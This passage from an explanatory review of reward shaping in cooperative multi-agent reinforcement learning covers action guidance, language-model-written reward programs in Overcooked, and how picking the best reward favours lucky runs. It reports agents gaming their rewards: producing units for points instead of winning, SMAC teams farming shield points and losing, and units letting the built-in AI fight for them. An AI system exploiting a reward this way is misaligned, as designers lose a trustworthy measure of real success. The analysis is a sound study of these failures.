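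The shaped reward in that task was a weak baseline, though, because it gave 5 points for winning and 7 for each combat unit, so producing one unit was worth more than winning the match. The experiment therefore shows that action guidance can work despite a badly weighted reward, but not whether it would beat a better-weighted one such as Farquhar and colleagues'.

In the production task, guidance didn't increase the number of combat units much, but it could change when the agent produced them. With the fast handover and skipping, the main agent learned to harvest and produce units at the same time. In one recorded game, it had three combat units by step 890, while the shaped agent took until step 1,410. The main agent's score fell temporarily midway through training, as it gave up the auxiliary's habits before it learned better ones.

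The right speed for the handover depended on the task. With the slow handover, the main agent copied the habit of harvesting everything first, which the method was supposed to prevent. With the fast one, it didn't learn to win full matches. Action guidance removes the need to weigh a kill against a win in the main agent's reward, but the designer has to choose a handover schedule, and a poor choice can bring back either the habits taught by the shaped reward or the difficulty of learning from sparse rewards.

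Skipping also had unpredictable effects. It raised the score for full matches from 0.11 to 0.52 with the slow handover but lowered the number of combat units. Huang and Ontañón call the results inconclusive.

In a SMAC team, each unit makes its own decisions. If ten units each followed the auxiliary 95% of the time and chose independently, all ten would follow it together on only 60% of steps. On the others, at least one unit would be following an inexperienced policy, possibly while its teammates needed it to hold a line. Switching the whole team at once would probably work better. The auxiliary would also have to win sometimes. If it only learned to collect points from shields, the main agent would have few wins to learn from.

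### Choosing a reward by the results it produces

Another approach is to train teams with several different shaped rewards and keep the reward whose team wins most often. A designer who adjusts the damage weights after looking at win rates is doing this by hand. LIIR does something similar automatically within a single training run, but it optimizes the team's return rather than its win rate.

In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) have a language model write the rewards. They tested the method in Overcooked-AI, a cooperative game in which two agents prepare soup in a cramped kitchen. The game has the same difficulty with sparse rewards as team combat games, because the team earns 20 points for each soup it delivers and nothing for the steps that lead up to it.

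The language model receives a description of the task and of the information the simulator provides, then writes four short programs that calculate extra rewards for each agent. The system rejects programs that produce invalid or random outputs, and it limits the size of the rewards. It then uses MAPPO to train a new pair of agents with each valid program, and compares the pairs only by their points for deliveries. The language model receives the results and writes four more programs.

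It also sees measurements of how the agents worked together. One measures how unevenly a program divides its rewards. For two agents with extra returns S₁ and S₂, it is

|S₁ − S₂| / (|S₁| + |S₂|)

In one measurement, zero means that both agents receive the same amount, and 1 can mean that one receives everything. Another measures how well one agent's actions predict the other's. These measurements can influence the next programs but play no part in choosing the winner.

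The table gives the average points from deliveries in a 200-step game.

| Kitchen | Sparse reward only | Best program, first round | Best program, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The proportional gains were largest in the two kitchens where the agents most easily got in each other's way or failed to pass ingredients. In Forced Coordination, where neither agent can make soup alone, the later programs also divided rewards more evenly between the two agents. That makes sense, since an agent that gets no feedback for its half of a handover has little to learn from.

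Urgun and Gungor report an average of 0.15 deliveries for the sparse reward in Coordination Ring, but this figure seems to be wrong, because 0.15 deliveries would be worth 3 points, not 13. They also describe the increase to 7.65 deliveries as nearly twelvefold, which would fit a starting value of 0.65. The improvement is large with either figure.

The comparison shows, unsurprisingly, that adding extra rewards works better than rewarding finished soups alone. It doesn't show that a language model writes better rewards than a person, because the table has no hand-written shaped reward. The search also trained up to eight pairs of agents per kitchen and kept the best.

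### How selection can go wrong

Choosing the best of several results favours lucky ones. If four equally good rewards each produce a SMAC team that wins half its battles, and a researcher tests each team in 32 battles, the best measured win rate will average about 59%. Differences between training runs can be much larger. QMIX's three runs on 3s5z_vs_3s6z with reduced sight, for example, ended very differently under the same reward, so a single run per reward would have been almost useless for ranking rewards on that map.

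Researchers can at least retest the winner in fresh battles. Zhang and colleagues did this for the control programs that their coding agent wrote. They used random seeds reserved for these tests and didn't show the agent the results, so it couldn't adjust its programs to them.

The search also needs some successes to compare. The Overcooked agents delivered at least an occasional soup without shaping, so the scores could distinguish better programs from worse ones. On a SMAC map where every candidate team loses every battle, all the rewards would get the same score, and the search would have the same problem as an agent trained only on wins. Searching this way also takes a lot of computation. Eight training runs of two million steps add up to 16 million steps, which is practical in SMAC, but few designers could repeat OpenAI Five's ten months of training eight times.

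Selecting rewards by wins would reject one that quickly teaches a team to collect points from shields and lose, but it might miss one that teaches this later. The team trained with MA-Trace learned to win before its win rate fell. Urgun and Gungor train each candidate for just 21 iterations, and SMAC's default reward could have passed a similarly short test before the exploit appeared. Limiting the size of each reward wouldn't prevent the exploit either, because a team can collect a small reward many times.

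Urgun and Gungor point out that someone still has to design a useful potential for potential-based shaping. A language model could propose potentials instead of arbitrary rewards, and the search could then compare them by win rate. The best policies would stay the same whichever potential was used, and the search would look for one that helps agents find them. Each candidate would still require a training run.

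### Exploits that raise the win rate

All of these methods rely on recorded wins being real ones. The SMAC units that let StarCraft II's built-in AI fight for them did win more battles. Potential-based shaping would leave that strategy as attractive as before. With action guidance, the main agent would learn the strategy from the wins, and a search over rewards would select whichever reward taught the strategy fastest.
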